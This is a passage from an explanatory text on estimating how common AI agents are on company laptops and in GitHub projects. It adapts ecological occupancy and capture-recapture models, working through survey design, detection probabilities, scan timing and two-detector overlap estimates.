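When p is uncertain, so is the number of scans needed. Sewell, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues (2012), in *When Is a Species Declining?*, calculated how many visits British reptile surveys need. Three or four visits were enough for 95% confidence with the four widespread species. But for the rare sand lizard, whose detection probability they estimated at 0.25 in one data set, even 80% confidence required an estimated six visits, with an interval from 2.8 to 27. A team with only a rough estimate of p should therefore also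 calculate K using the low end of the range for p.

### What the model assumes

The model rests on four assumptions, and agents can break each of them.

*Closure.* Employees install and remove agents during a survey. Three uninstalled AI tools had left folders behind on the workstation that Canale and Soulis scanned, so trying a tool and dropping it is not unusual. As with Ollama hosts that ran only briefly, the model treats the resulting true absences as misses and usually overestimates prevalence. Suppose that detection is perfect and a team scans 1,000 laptops four times. One hundred laptops have an agent during the first two scans only, and another hundred during the last two only. Prevalence is 10% at every scan, and 20% of laptops have an agent at some point. Every laptop with a hit has two 1s and two 0s, so the model estimates p at 0.46 and prevalence at 22%, higher than either true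 figure.

Ecologists have found that closure fails even over short periods. Rota and Fletcher (2009), in *Occupancy estimation and the closure assumption*, tested it on bird counts and found violations for 71% of species over three weeks in Montana and for all species over eight days in New Hampshire. They too conclude that violations typically cause overestimates.

The problem is milder when an agent comes and goes at random. According to the manual for PRESENCE, a free US Geological Survey program for fitting these models, random absences needn't ruin the analysis, but they change what the parameters mean. "Occupancy" becomes use of the site at some time, and "detection" becomes the chance that the animal is there and the surveyor notices it. If 40% of laptops run an agent half the time, and a scan catches a running agent with probability 0.6, the model will estimate ψ = 0.4 and p = 0.3.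 This ψ is the correct share of laptops that use agents, but it is twice the share running one at any moment.

*Independent surveys.* The result of one scan must not affect or predict the result of the next, beyond the fact that both scans look at the same laptop. Running all five scans within a few seconds breaks this rule, because an agent that is idle during the first will probably be idle during the rest. In the extreme case, the invented company would have 120 laptops with five hits and 880 with none. The model would then estimate p as 1 and prevalence as 12%, the same prevalence estimate as the first scan alone would give.

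Regular schedules can have the same effect over longer periods. One of Canale and Soulis's test agents called a language model every ten seconds and closed its connection after five. Their scans fell at nearly the same moments of every run. Over fifteen runs, the detector caught the agent whenever the third scan began less than about 26 seconds after the start, and missed it in the other runs, when that scan began up to a second later. An hourly scan could likewise miss an hourly job every time, which would make the estimate of prevalence too low. Canale and Soulis avoided the problem in a separate test by scanning at random intervals.

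Dependence can also bias the estimate upwards. Their detector normally shows the user a notice when it finds an agent. If the user then removes the agent, later scans find nothing, and the model treats those zeros as missed detections. If no laptop ever had a second hit, the estimated prevalence would be at or near 100%. The detector's silent mode suits a survey better. Ahizi and colleagues worried about a similar reaction in crocodiles, which may learn to dive when a boat approaches. The estimated detection probability fell over five nights from 0.80 to 0.67 for one species and from 0.85 to 0.77 for the other, although the animals generally showed no clear increase in wariness.

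Surveyors can also change their behaviour, by searching harder once they know something is there. Karavarsamis and Huggins analysed records of the growling grass frog from 27 Australian sites, each visited four times. Their estimate of the detection probability p was 0.89 from visits after the first detection and 0.78 from all visits, and they suggest that the initial detection probability may have differed from the later one. Estimated occupancy was 56% either way, because four visits at such high detection rates miss almost no occupied sites. At p = 0.3 the same difference would matter, so a security team should compare the two estimates of p before trusting its result.

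Laptops also need to be independent of each other. Those that the IT department set up identically are effectively duplicates, like hosts built from one template. They don't bias the estimate in a predictable direction, but they make the standard error too small.

The basic model gives every agent the same detection probability, p, but agents leave very different traces. In a snapshot of public repositories from December 2024, Khosravani and Mockus found the configuration file of GitHub Copilot in 92,276 projects, while fewer than 0.5% of commits bore its mark. For the coding agent Aider, they found only four configuration files in the whole collection but 25,215 commits. A scan for configuration files would therefore find many Copilot projects and almost no Aider projects. Unless the model accounts for this variation, it overestimates p and underestimates prevalence, because easily found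 agents dominate the histories with at least one detection.

The model assumes there are no false positives, so it treats a single hit as proof of presence. But a folder left by an uninstalled agent can produce a false hit, and so can an ordinary script that runs commands while connected to a service unrelated to AI. These false hits make the model overestimate prevalence.

### Letting ψ and p vary with what surveyors know

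Some variation is predictable from facts that a team can record, such as a laptop's operating system, its owner's team or the time of a scan. Statisticians call such facts covariates. They enter the model through the logit, which turns a probability between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value:

log(ψ / (1−ψ)) = a₀ + a₁ × (engineering team)

log(p / (1−p)) = b₀ + b₁ × (working hours)

Here "engineering team" is 1 for laptops in that team and 0 for others, and "working hours" is 1 for scans made during the working day. The computer estimates a₀, a₁, b₀ and b₁ instead of a single ψ and p. Averaging the fitted ψ over all the laptops then gives overall prevalence.

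In another invented case, suppose b₀ is −1.4 and b₁ is 1.1. Then p is 0.20 at night and 0.43 in working hours. If prevalence is 40%, a laptop with five clean scans has an 18% chance of having an agent if the scans were made at night, and a 4% chance if they were made in working hours.

A covariate for ψ must stay constant throughout the survey, because the true state does. A covariate for p, such as the time of day, the laptop's battery state or whether the scan ran with administrator rights, can change from scan to scan. On the Windows machine that Canale and Soulis tested, a scan without those rights could not inspect other accounts' processes.

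The surveyors must also be able to record a covariate even when a scan finds nothing. This excludes the agent's brand, one of the most useful facts, because surveyors don't know the brand of an agent they didn't detect.

The same covariate can belong in both equations. Suppose that 40% of Windows laptops and 40% of Linux laptops have an agent, but that a scanner written for Windows has a detection probability of 0.3 on Windows and 0.1 on Linux. After five scans, the naive estimates are 33% and 16%, so agents seem half as common on Linux. Among laptops with at least one hit, the average is 1.80 hits on Windows and 1.22 on Linux, which shows that the scanner detects agents less reliably on Linux. The model can account for this if the team lets p depend on the operating system. If the team lets only ψ vary, the model will estimate a difference in prevalence that doesn't exist.

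In ecology, covariates for detection often matter. Ahizi and colleagues detected slender-snouted crocodiles less readily where they saw more fishing nets. Rayan and Linkie allowed for the distance walked, recent rain and differences between observers. MacKenzie and colleagues compared models using AIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. For spring peepers, models that let detection vary with air temperature scored far better than those that didn't, but estimated occupancy hardly changed. For American toads, all four models scored about equally well, so 29 wetlands were too few to show whether temperature or habitat mattered.

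Covariates can also make an estimate worse when hits are few. Sewell and colleagues had 16 encounters with sand lizards at 29 sites in 2010. One model, in which detection depended on the observer's experience, dominated their analysis and raised estimated occupancy to 32%, against a naive 22%. Without that model, the results were broadly similar to those from their other data sets, where the estimated and naive figures nearly agreed. The number of possible models also grows quickly with each added covariate. If each of ten covariates can enter the equation for ψ, the equation for p, both or neither, there are 2²⁰ possible models, or just over a million. A security team with a few hundred laptops would do better to choose two or three covariates before it sees the data. The operating system and the time of the scan are good candidates for p, and the owner's team is a good candidate for ψ.

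## Designing the repeat survey

A security team that can run 1,000 scans could scan 500 laptops twice, 200 laptops five times or 100 laptops ten times. Scanning more laptops reduces sampling error, while scanning each laptop more times gives a better estimate of the detection probability p. The best balance depends on both p and the prevalence ψ, so the team has to guess them before it starts.

### Dividing 1,000 scans

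MacKenzie and Royle (2005), in *Designing occupancy studies*, derived a formula for the variance of the prevalence estimate, which is the square of its standard error. If a team scans s laptops K times each,

variance = (ψ/s) × [(1−ψ) + (1−p*) / (p* − Kp(1−p)^(K−1))]

where p* = 1−(1−p)^K is again the chance that at least one of the K scans finds an agent that is there.

The 1−ψ in the brackets accounts for ordinary sampling error, which would remain even if scans never missed. The fraction after it is the extra variance that misses cause. Its numerator is the chance that all K scans miss an agent. Its denominator is the chance that they find it at least twice, since Kp(1−p)^(K−1) is the chance of exactly one hit. Second hits matter because they show how often scans succeed on a laptop known to have an agent. With one scan per laptop there are no second hits, so the denominator is zero and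 the variance is infinite.

Suppose ψ is 0.4 and p is 0.3. With two scans per laptop, both miss an agent with probability 0.49 and both find it with probability 0.09, so the fraction is 0.49/0.09, or 5.4. For 500 laptops the variance is (0.4/500) × (0.6 + 5.4), or 0.0048, and the standard error is 0.070. With five scans the fraction falls to 0.36, and with ten it falls to 0.03. But at ten scans per laptop, the same 1,000 scans cover only 100 laptops, and the standard error rises again because the sample is so small.

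| Use of about 1,000 scans | Laptops | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 scans each | 500 | 0.070 |
| 3 scans each | 333 | 0.051 |
| 5 scans each | 200 | 0.044 |
| 10 scans each | 100 | 0.050 |
| Up to 8 scans each, stopping at the first hit | about 165 | 0.042 |
| 5 scans on 100 laptops, 1 scan on 500 others | 600 | 0.054 |

The 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points with two scans per laptop and 9 with five. Matching the precision of the five-scan design with only two scans per laptop would take about 2,500 scans. Anything from four to seven scans per laptop gives a standard error of 0.044 or 0.045, so the choice within that range hardly matters. Sewell and colleagues ask whether it is better to use 1,000 reptile surveys to visit 250 sites four times or 100 sites ten times. At these values of ψ and p, visiting 250 sites gives the smaller standard error, 0.045 compared with 0.050.

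The best number of repeats doesn't depend on the budget, so MacKenzie and Royle could tabulate it. At p = 0.3, it is five scans per laptop for any prevalence up to 40%, and ten when prevalence is 90%. Scans of laptops without an agent provide no information about p, so when agents are rare it is better to scan more laptops fewer times each. Many more repeats are needed when p is low. At a prevalence of 40%, the best number is three if p is 0.5 and seventeen if p is 0.1.

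A wrong guess about p can make the estimate much less precise. If the team plans five scans for each of 200 laptops and p turns out to be 0.1, the standard error is 0.125 instead of 0.044. Even the best division of the same 1,000 scans would give 0.079. A small pilot survey is therefore worthwhile, and so are a few more repeats than the table recommends. MacKenzie and Royle advise at least three surveys per site when p is above 0.5, and more when it is lower.

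The table assumes that all scans take the same effort. On a laptop, the first scan usually takes far more effort than later ones, because someone has to install the scanner and perhaps get the owner's agreement. If the first scan takes ten times as much effort as a repeat, the best number of scans at ψ = 0.4 and p = 0.3 rises from five to eight.

The formula also assumes a large sample. *Sampling design trade-offs in occupancy studies with imperfect detection* (Bailey, Hines and colleagues, 2007) describes a free program, GENPRES, that tests a design by simulation. The user supplies the number of sites, the number of surveys and plausible values of ψ and p. The program generates many artificial sets of detection histories, fits the model to each and reports how far the estimates differ from the true values. A security team planning to scan only 50 laptops should run this check before relying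 on the formula.

### Stopping early or repeating only some scans

In a removal design, as ecologists call it, surveyors stop scanning a laptop after its first hit and use the scans this saves on other laptops. With the same ψ and p, the best maximum is eight scans per laptop. A laptop with an agent then takes 3.1 scans on average and one without takes all eight, so 1,000 scans cover about 165 laptops. The standard error is 0.042, about 4% lower than when every laptop gets five scans.

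The removal design's gain is larger when agents are common. At a prevalence of 80% and p = 0.3, the standard design's error is 42% larger than the removal design's. In another of MacKenzie and Royle's examples, with a prevalence of 70% and p = 0.4, reaching a standard error of 0.04 takes 915 surveys with the standard design and about 578 with the removal design. Below a prevalence of about 30%, the standard design usually does slightly better.

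For agents, the scans that a removal design saves by stopping at the first hit rarely seem worth the information lost. Later scans show whether p changes once the scanner has found something, for instance because a notice led the user to remove the agent. They could also cast doubt on a false first hit. MacKenzie and Royle suspect that the removal design is less robust in general, and they suggest a compromise that splits the effort equally between a standard design and a removal design.

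Double sampling means scanning some laptops repeatedly and the rest only once, then using the repeated group to estimate p for everyone. MacKenzie recommended it in earlier papers, but later calculations with Royle showed little benefit. At p = 0.3, the best share of effort to spend on single scans is zero at every prevalence they tabulated. The last row of the table above shows the loss from double sampling. The design starts to help when p is high and prevalence is low, because estimating p then takes few scans.

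### What one scan catches

All of these designs need a value for p. The closest to a measured value for agents comes from Canale and Soulis's November 2026 study of Windows computers. Their program, Agent Detector, reads Windows's existing records of running processes, open connections, recently contacted domain names, installed software, settings and past activity. It compares these records with a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for services that agents contact. If a process is in contact with a language model and has started a command shell, the program reports a probable agent. It has to identify the service because plenty of ordinary software also holds a connection open while running commands.

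Canale and Soulis tested the program on 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components that were not agents by themselves, and 9 harmless workloads. It flagged none of the harmless workloads. The synthetic agents were scripts that left the same traces as an agent but had no language model making decisions. Most contacted a real model service every five seconds with an invalid key and sent a harmless command to a shell. Each test lasted about half a minute and included three scans. They ran the full set of tests five times with an ordinary user's rights and five times with an administrator's, all on one laptop.

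With ordinary rights, the program detected all 12 agents in most runs. This result is a poor guide to p in an office because nearly all the agents were busy throughout, the scans came seconds after they started, and the developers had corrected the program after seeing it fail on some of the same tests. With only 12 agents, the 95% interval for the share detected is also wide, from 74% to 100%.

A separate experiment on the intermittent agent comes closer to measuring p. The agent held a connection open for about five seconds in every ten, and Canale and Soulis scanned it 40 times over about seven minutes, at random intervals of 4 to 11 seconds. The program reported the agent in 15 of the 40 scans, a rate of 0.38 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.54).

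The earlier formula then gives 7 independent scans for a 95% chance of detection, or 12 and 4 at the ends of the interval. The interval accounts only for sampling error in 40 scans of a single agent, so agents with different activity patterns could easily fall outside it.

### Agents that are installed but idle

The agent had an open connection at only 18 of the 40 scans, and the program reported it at 15 of those 18. We can therefore split the detection probability into two parts:

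p = availability × chance of detecting an available agent = 18/40 × 15/18 = 0.38

Availability is the chance that an agent shows any detectable trace at the moment of a scan. Low availability accounts for most of the misses here, so a better scanner would help little. Even a scanner that never missed an open connection would have caught this agent in only 45% of the scans.

The rate of 0.38 applies only while the agent is working. If its owner uses it a fifth of the time and it leaves no trace the scanner can find between uses, p for a scan at a random moment is 0.2 × 0.375, or 0.075. A 95% chance of detection then takes 39 independent scans, or between 27 and 64 across the interval. The one-fifth figure is an assumption, and Canale and Soulis note that the share of time real agents hold an identifiable connection has not yet been measured.

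Five scans per laptop are too few when p is this low. With 200 laptops and a prevalence of 40%, the standard error would be 0.17, which makes the estimate nearly useless. Twenty scans per laptop would reduce it to 0.046.

One scan by Agent Detector takes about 0.15 seconds, so twenty take about three seconds. Making the scans independent is harder. If the team runs seven scans within a few minutes, at a random point in the day, there is an 80% chance that the agent is idle for all seven. The chance of detection then can't exceed 20%, however many scans the team adds in those few minutes. Seven scans at random times on different days would find the agent with probability 1 − 0.925⁷, or 42%.

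Ecologists face the same kind of absence. *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys* (Rhinehart, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2026) describes birds that move around their territories and are sometimes out of range of the observer or microphone. It suggests multi-scale models as one remedy, which estimate availability separately but need a third layer of repeats, such as minutes within a visit. For laptops, the three layers would be laptops, sessions and scans within a session.

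A session of three scans, spaced a random few seconds or minutes apart, finds an agent that is working at the time with probability 1 − 0.625³, or 0.76. If the agent works a fifth of the time, a session finds it with probability 0.15. The team then needs 19 sessions, or 57 scans, for a 95% chance of finding it, which is more scans than before but on fewer separate occasions. Two sessions a day for ten working days would be enough if an agent that is idle in the morning is no more likely than usual to be idle in the afternoon. Single scans on the same 20 occasions would have only a 79% chance of finding the agent.

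The basic occupancy model can handle such data if the team treats each session as one survey and records a detection when any scan in that session finds an agent. This discards some information but avoids treating scans a minute apart as independent.

More than two or three occasions are also preferable because they can reveal that p varies between sites. Rhinehart and colleagues compare two landscapes. In one, birds occupy 50% of the sites and p is 0.8 everywhere. In the other, they occupy 80% of the sites, but p is close to 1 at some and close to 0 at others. With two visits per site, the two data sets look almost the same, and the basic model estimates occupancy at 50% and 52%. With ten visits, the data sets are easy to tell apart, although the model still underestimates occupancy in the second landscape, at 64%. MacKenzie and Royle's formula assumes that p is the same everywhere, so it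 doesn't account for this benefit of extra visits.

### Choosing the times

Regular timing can undo the benefit of repeats, as it did on the bench, where the scans kept falling at the same points in the intermittent agent's cycle. Three independent scans with p = 0.38 would have caught the agent in about three runs out of four. The actual scans caught it in three of five runs with ordinary rights and none of five with administrator rights. Because timing affected these results, the totals alone don't show that administrator rights make detection worse.

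*Framework for IP Performance Metrics* (Paxson, 1998), a paper on network measurement, warns that periodic measurements may capture only part of a periodic behaviour if the two periods match or one is a multiple of the other. People can also anticipate a regular measurement and change their behaviour. An employee who knows that the scanner runs on the hour could close an unapproved agent five minutes beforehand.

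The recommended remedy is to separate measurements by random intervals drawn from an exponential distribution, so that the time since the last measurement doesn't help predict when the next will come. For an average of λ measurements an hour, each gap is −ln(U)/λ hours, where U is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An equivalent method is to fix the number of measurements and choose each one's time uniformly at random from the period.

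If a team draws only a few scan times at random from the whole survey period, two may fall close together, which can waste a scan. For the survey of 1 to 12 March defined earlier, the team could split the ten working days into five two-day blocks and draw one random moment of working time in each block. It should draw separate times for every laptop.

Agent Detector's schedule would need changing for such a survey. By default, it scans two minutes after every logon, then every hour, and runs any missed scan as soon as the laptop wakes. This suits monitoring, but in a prevalence survey many scans would run when the owner has just sat down and may not have opened an agent yet.

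Giving each laptop its own random scan times also prevents differences in timing from looking like differences between laptops. MacKenzie and Royle give the example of surveying one site only on day 1 and another only on day 2. If detection is harder on day 2, the second site will seem less likely to be occupied. In the Yellowstone pilot data that Bailey and colleagues used, the chance of detecting tiger salamanders rose from between 0.12 and 0.33 in early June to about 0.70 at the end of July. A team that scans the sales department in the first week and the engineers in the second has the same problem if the scanner receives an update in between.

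### Evidence that expires

Random timing doesn't help if the evidence disappears soon after an agent starts. Before a program contacts a service, Windows usually looks up the service's name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, and stores the resulting address for a limited time. Agent Detector uses these stored records to identify the service a program is connected to. Without them, the address is often of little use, because many model providers use content-delivery networks, whose servers carry traffic for many unrelated sites.

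Canale and Soulis tested how long this evidence lasts. In each of three repetitions, they ran synthetic agents that kept one connection open to each of four such providers, and scanned the agents every 15 seconds for six minutes. All 12 connections stayed open to the end. The program identified the provider in 168 of the 288 scans, but never more than 295 seconds after the start. For OpenAI, the evidence lasted 55 seconds in the first repetition, ten seconds in the second and no time in the third.

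The figure of 168/288, or 58%, depends on how long the agents stayed connected, so it would be a mistake to use it as a detection probability. The evidence lasted an average of about three and a half minutes per connection, which is 58% of a six-minute connection, about 6% of an hour-long one, and less than 1% of an eight-hour one. An agent that stays connected all day can therefore be harder to identify than one that keeps reconnecting. In a second test, the agents closed their connections two seconds after each call and had to look up the name again. The program identified the provider in 25 of the 31 scans that found an agent connected.

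These misses are not independent either. Once the stored name has expired, every later scan of the same connection fails for the same reason, so a typical history would be 1 1 1 0 0 0. The basic model would treat the three zeros as independent misses.

The best remedy is to use evidence that lasts longer. Anthropic publishes a range of addresses reserved for its own service, so a connection to that range identifies the provider at any time. For other providers, Canale and Soulis suggest that a scanner could keep its own record of recent name look-ups, but it would have to run continuously to do this. Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool, can record each new process, connection and look-up. Surveyors could use such a log to check whether an agent was active at any time during the day. Each day would then count as one scan, with a much higher p.

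Combining several kinds of evidence also helps, because each kind misses agents at different times. Settings files and installation records remain when an agent is idle, although some also remain after its owner has removed it. On the test laptop, Claude Code left every kind of trace that Agent Detector looks for, including a running process, a connection, settings folders and a code editor extension. A short home-made script left only a connection and a shell. Combining evidence will therefore raise p a good deal for commercial products but hardly at all for home-made agents. Detecting those agents requires well-timed scans or a continuous log.

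### When agents come and go

Spreading scans over several weeks makes them more independent but makes closure less plausible. If owners remove 20% of agents each month, as in the earlier example, about 10% disappear within two weeks and about 4% within five days.

MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2003), in *Estimating site occupancy, colonization, and local extinction*, extended the occupancy model to deal with such changes. The team surveys the laptops in several short periods, such as the first week of each month, and scans each laptop several times per period. The model assumes closure within a period and allows changes between periods. It has two new parameters:

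- γ (gamma), the appearance rate, is the chance that a laptop without an agent in one period has one in the next. Ecologists call it colonization.
- ε (epsilon), the disappearance rate, is the chance that a laptop with an agent in one period has none in the next. Ecologists call it local extinction.

Prevalence in the second period follows from prevalence in the first:

ψ₂ = ψ₁(1−ε) + (1−ψ₁)γ

If 40% of laptops have an agent, and each month 20% of those without one gain one (γ) and 20% of those with one lose it (ε), prevalence a month later is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 44%. If the rates stay the same, prevalence levels off at γ/(γ+ε), or 50%.

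Suppose a laptop has the history 0 1 0 in January and 0 0 0 in February. The agent was there in January. By February it had either stayed and escaped three scans, or gone:

Pr(0 1 0, 0 0 0) = ψ₁p(1−p)² × [(1−ε)(1−p)³ + ε]

With p = 0.3 and ε = 0.2, the two terms in the brackets are 0.274 and 0.2, so there is still a 58% chance that the laptop has an agent in February.

If the team ignores misses, it will mistake them for turnover. Suppose every agent stays in place from January to February and the team scans three times each month. With p = 0.3, the scans find an agent in a given month with probability 0.66, so about a third of the laptops that had a hit in January will have none in February. Surveying only once per period is worse, because the team then can't separate p from the appearance and disappearance rates. MacKenzie and colleagues warn that the resulting estimates would be wrong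 by an unknown amount in an unknown direction.

Surveyors looked for tiger salamanders at 40 farm ponds and wetlands in Minnesota and found them at 20% of the sites in 2000 and 28% in 2001, an apparent rise of 41%. But the model's estimate of detection probability rose from 0.27 to 0.65, and its estimates of occupancy were almost equal, at 28% and 29%. The occupancy estimates had standard errors of seven or eight percentage points, so a moderate real change was still possible.

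The team can also use the model to test closure. It can treat the two weeks of a survey as separate periods, then compare a version in which agents appear and disappear with one in which both rates are zero. For the salamanders, the version with no changes between years received 8% of the statistical weight, so the data favoured some turnover but did not rule out zero turnover. With few scans per week, this test will often be inconclusive.

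Detecting a trend takes a larger survey than measuring prevalence once. Sewell and colleagues calculated that an 85% chance of detecting a 15% decline in any of four common British reptiles would require two surveys, each with 886 sites visited three times or 688 visited four times. For a 30% decline, 212 or 167 sites would be enough. By the same method, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agent prevalence from 40% to 50% would require about 640 laptops per survey, each scanned five times. This assumes that each scan has a 30% chance of detecting an agent that is present, and that each survey uses a fresh random sample. With perfect detection, about 385 laptops per survey would be enough.

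*Dynamic occupancy models in unmarked* (Kéry and Chandler, 2016) explains how to fit the model with unmarked, a package for the statistical language R. It describes the method as applying to "things" at "sites", so the method isn't limited to animals. In simulations by MacKenzie and colleagues, the estimates were largely unbiased unless both p and the number of surveys per period were small. With two surveys per period and p = 0.2, the model tended to overestimate disappearance, and at low to moderate occupancy it also overestimated appearance and occupancy.

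The model also misses agents that employees install and remove between survey periods. If an employee installs an agent on 10 March and removes it on 20 March, surveys in the first week of each month will never find it, and the estimated rates will not include it. The prevalence estimate for each survey week can still be correct, but a team that wants to know how many laptops had an agent at any time in the year would need more frequent surveys or a continuous log.

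## Using different detectors in place of repeated scans

Repeating a scan doesn't help if every scan checks the same evidence. Suppose surveyors search a code repository for CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code. If the developers keep it somewhere else, every search will miss it, and the occupancy model can't correct for the misses.

A second detector that looks for different evidence, such as the agent's name in the record of changes, can find some of the repositories that the file search missed. If the two detectors succeed and fail independently, we can use the number of repositories that both found to estimate how many both missed.

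### Estimating the misses from the overlap

Suppose 400 of a company's 1,000 laptops have an agent. A settings scan looks for agents' configuration files and finds half of the 400. A network scan looks for connections to language models and finds 30% of the 400. If the scans are independent, the expected results are as follows.

| | Network scan finds an agent | Network scan finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
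| **Settings scan finds an agent** | 60 | 140 |
| **Settings scan finds nothing** | 60 | 740 (140 with an agent, 600 without) |

The team knows the four totals but not how the 740 divide. It can estimate this by using the laptops the network scan found to test the settings scan. The network scan found 120 laptops with agents, and the settings scan found 60 of those, so the settings scan's estimated detection probability is 0.5. The settings scan found 200 laptops with agents in total, so the estimated number of laptops with agents is 200 / 0.5 = 400.

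In general, write a for the number of units that both detectors find, b for those that only one of them finds and c for those that only the other finds. Then

estimated units with an agent = (a + b)(a + c) / a

estimated units that both detectors missed = b × c / a

In the example, the second formula gives 140 × 60 / 60, or 140. Dividing the estimated 400 by the 1,000 laptops surveyed gives a prevalence of 40%.

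This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, the simplest form of capture-recapture. The Danish biologist C. G. Johannes Petersen used it in 1896 to estimate numbers of plaice. A biologist marks the animals in one catch, releases them, and counts how many in a later catch have marks. When the overlap is small, analysts often use Chapman's version, (a + b + 1)(a + c + 1) / (a + 1) − 1, which is less biased.

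For two surveys, the occupancy model gives the same answer if each detector has its own detection probability, p. The model then has three unknowns (prevalence and the two detection probabilities), and the four totals contain exactly three independent pieces of information. It therefore fits almost any data perfectly, so a good fit is not evidence that its assumptions hold.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies capture-recapture to deaths in the Gaza conflict, sets out four assumptions behind the two-list estimate. The population must not change between the lists, every member must be equally likely to appear on a given list, the lists must be independent, and records must be matched across them without error. Matching errors are easy to overlook. If six of the 60 laptops in the overlap changed their names between the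 scans, the team would count only 54 matches, and the estimate would rise from 400 to 444 even though both scans worked.

### Coding agents on GitHub

In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) ran two detectors of this sort on 12,794 projects created after 29 August 2025, each with at least 10 stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code.

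The file detector searched each project's file list and its .gitignore, which names files that developers keep out of the shared repository, for the names of agents' configuration and instruction files. The commit detector looked for agents listed as authors or co-authors of commits, and for pull requests (requests that a project's maintainers accept a set of changes) that agents had opened. The detectors came from the team's earlier study, *Agentic Much?*, which used patterns including 93 for files and 79 for authors to recognise 63 agents.

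Both detectors found traces in 5,624 of the new projects. Another 2,056 had only file traces, and 1,510 had only commit traces. The overlap formula gives an estimate of 2,056 × 1,510 / 5,624, or 552, projects that both detectors missed. Adding these to the 9,190 projects with any trace (72% of the sample) brings the estimated total to 9,742 (76%).

Robbes and colleagues also report 9,742, which they call a high estimate. They reached it by a different route. The commit detector found traces in 73.23% of the 7,680 projects with file traces, and they assumed that it would find the same share of the agents in projects without file traces. It found 1,510 there, so the true number should be 1,510 / 0.7323, or 2,062. Adding 7,680 gives 9,742. In symbols, they computed

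(a + b) + c ÷ [a / (a + b)] = (a + b)(a + c) / a

which is the Lincoln–Petersen estimator. The team had already made the same calculation in *Agentic Much?*, so published corrections for missed agents do exist, although they cover only coding agents in fairly active public projects.

The team repeated the analysis on 127,670 older projects.

| | New projects | Older projects | New ÷ older |
|---|---|---|---|
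| Found by both detectors | 5,624 | 12,135 | |
| File traces only | 2,056 | 6,633 | |
| Commit traces only | 1,510 | 15,015 | |
| Estimated missed by both | 552 | 8,207 | |
| Prevalence from files alone | 60.0% | 14.7% | 4.1 |
| Prevalence from any trace | 71.8% | 26.5% | 2.7 |
| Prevalence corrected for misses | 76.1% | 32.9% | 2.3 |
| Detection probability, files | 0.79 | 0.45 | |
| Detection probability, commits | 0.73 | 0.65 | |

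The file detector alone makes agents seem four times as common in new projects as in older ones, but the corrected ratio is 2.3. Most of the difference arises because the detector finds an estimated 79% of the new projects that have agents but only 45% of the older ones. A plausible reason is that one contributor to a large, established project can use an agent without adding a shared instruction file.

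If there are no false alarms, at least 26.5% of the older projects have agents. Four times that is 106%, so the fourfold difference can't be right, no matter how many projects the two detectors missed.

Changes in detection also exaggerate the trend. *Agentic Much?* scanned almost the same set of older projects on 21 February 2026, about six weeks before the newer run. Between the two runs, the share with file traces grew by 22%, from 12.1% to 14.7%. The corrected share grew less, by 15%, from 28.7% to 32.9%, because the file detector's estimated detection probability rose from 0.42 to 0.45.

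*Agentic Much?* calls the high estimate a very rough approximation. It is rough because nobody can inspect the projects that have no traces to see whether the detectors' misses are independent. Sampling error adds little, since with this many projects the usual 95% margin on the 76% is about half a percentage point.

The two detectors also measure slightly different things. A configuration file shows that an agent was granted a privilege, while a commit shows that the agent used it. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* points out that a project with agent files and no agent commits may not be using the agent. If 500 of the 2,056 new projects with only file traces were not using agents, the estimated number using them would fall to 9,108, or 71%.

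The 76% also does not apply to new GitHub projects in general. Robbes and colleagues warn that requiring at least 100 commits may favour projects that use agents when every project is only a few months old.

They also found signs that much agent activity escapes detection. Commits they classed as human added a median of 29 lines in new projects and 10 in older ones. They consider such a jump in human output implausible and suspect that agents made many of these commits without leaving a signature. If so, they undercounted agents' commits, but many of the missed commits may be in projects they had already identified as using agents.

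### When the detectors' misses go together

*Agentic Much?* notes that a project could escape both detectors if its developer kept Claude Code's settings in a separate repository and told the agent not to sign its commits. If developers who do one of these things tend to do the other, the detectors are positively dependent, meaning they find the same projects more often than independent detectors would. The overlap formula then underestimates how many projects both detectors miss, so the estimated total is too low.

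A partial test using the .gitignore data suggests that developers who keep their agent files private also leave fewer traces in commits. In 1,511 of the new projects, the only file traces were in .gitignore, which means the developers had kept all their agent files private. The commit detector found traces in 58% of those projects, compared with 77% of the projects with visible agent files. In the older projects, the shares were 49% and 68%. Some of the difference may arise because developers copy a standard .gitignore that lists an agent nobody on the project uses.

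If the commit detector's success rate in projects without any file traces is also 58%, instead of the 73% used in the high estimate, the 1,510 projects it found there would represent 2,584 with agents. Prevalence among new projects would then be 80% instead of 76%. The same adjustment would raise prevalence among older projects from 33% to 39%.

Two detectors can be dependent across all agents even if they are independent within each type of agent. For example, 2,000 repositories might have agents, half with conspicuous ones and half with discreet ones. If each detector finds a conspicuous agent with probability 0.8 and a discreet one with probability 0.1, each will find agents in about 900 repositories, and about 650 of those will be found by both. The estimate is then 900 × 900 / 650, or about 1,246, far below the true 2,000.

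Now suppose that half of the 2,000 repositories use an agent that usually works through pull requests, and half use one that usually commits directly. A search of pull requests finds the first agent with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.1, and a search of commits does the reverse. Each search again finds 900 repositories, but they share only 160. The estimate is 5,062, about two and a half times the true number. The overestimate comes from negative dependence, which means that a unit found by one detector is less likely than average to be found by the other.

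In both examples, applying the formula to each type of agent separately gives the correct 1,000. A team should therefore run the formula separately for each product where it has enough data. The team doesn't need to know which products it missed, because the formula uses only the agents that at least one detector found. But it shouldn't add the estimates for different products, because one repository can have several agents.

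Public health researchers have the same difficulty with lists of patients. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) mentions cancer registries that compare death certificates with hospital discharge records. Severe cases are more likely to appear in both, which may cause positive dependence. Clinics that turn away patients from neighbouring districts produce negative dependence.

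Both kinds of dependence probably affect agents on GitHub. Secretive developers hide both configuration files and commits, which creates positive dependence. Some products, such as Aider, leave many commits and hardly any configuration files, and others do the reverse, which creates negative dependence. The .gitignore comparison suggests that the positive dependence is stronger, but it provides little evidence about projects where developers have hidden everything.

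### Lists that barely overlap

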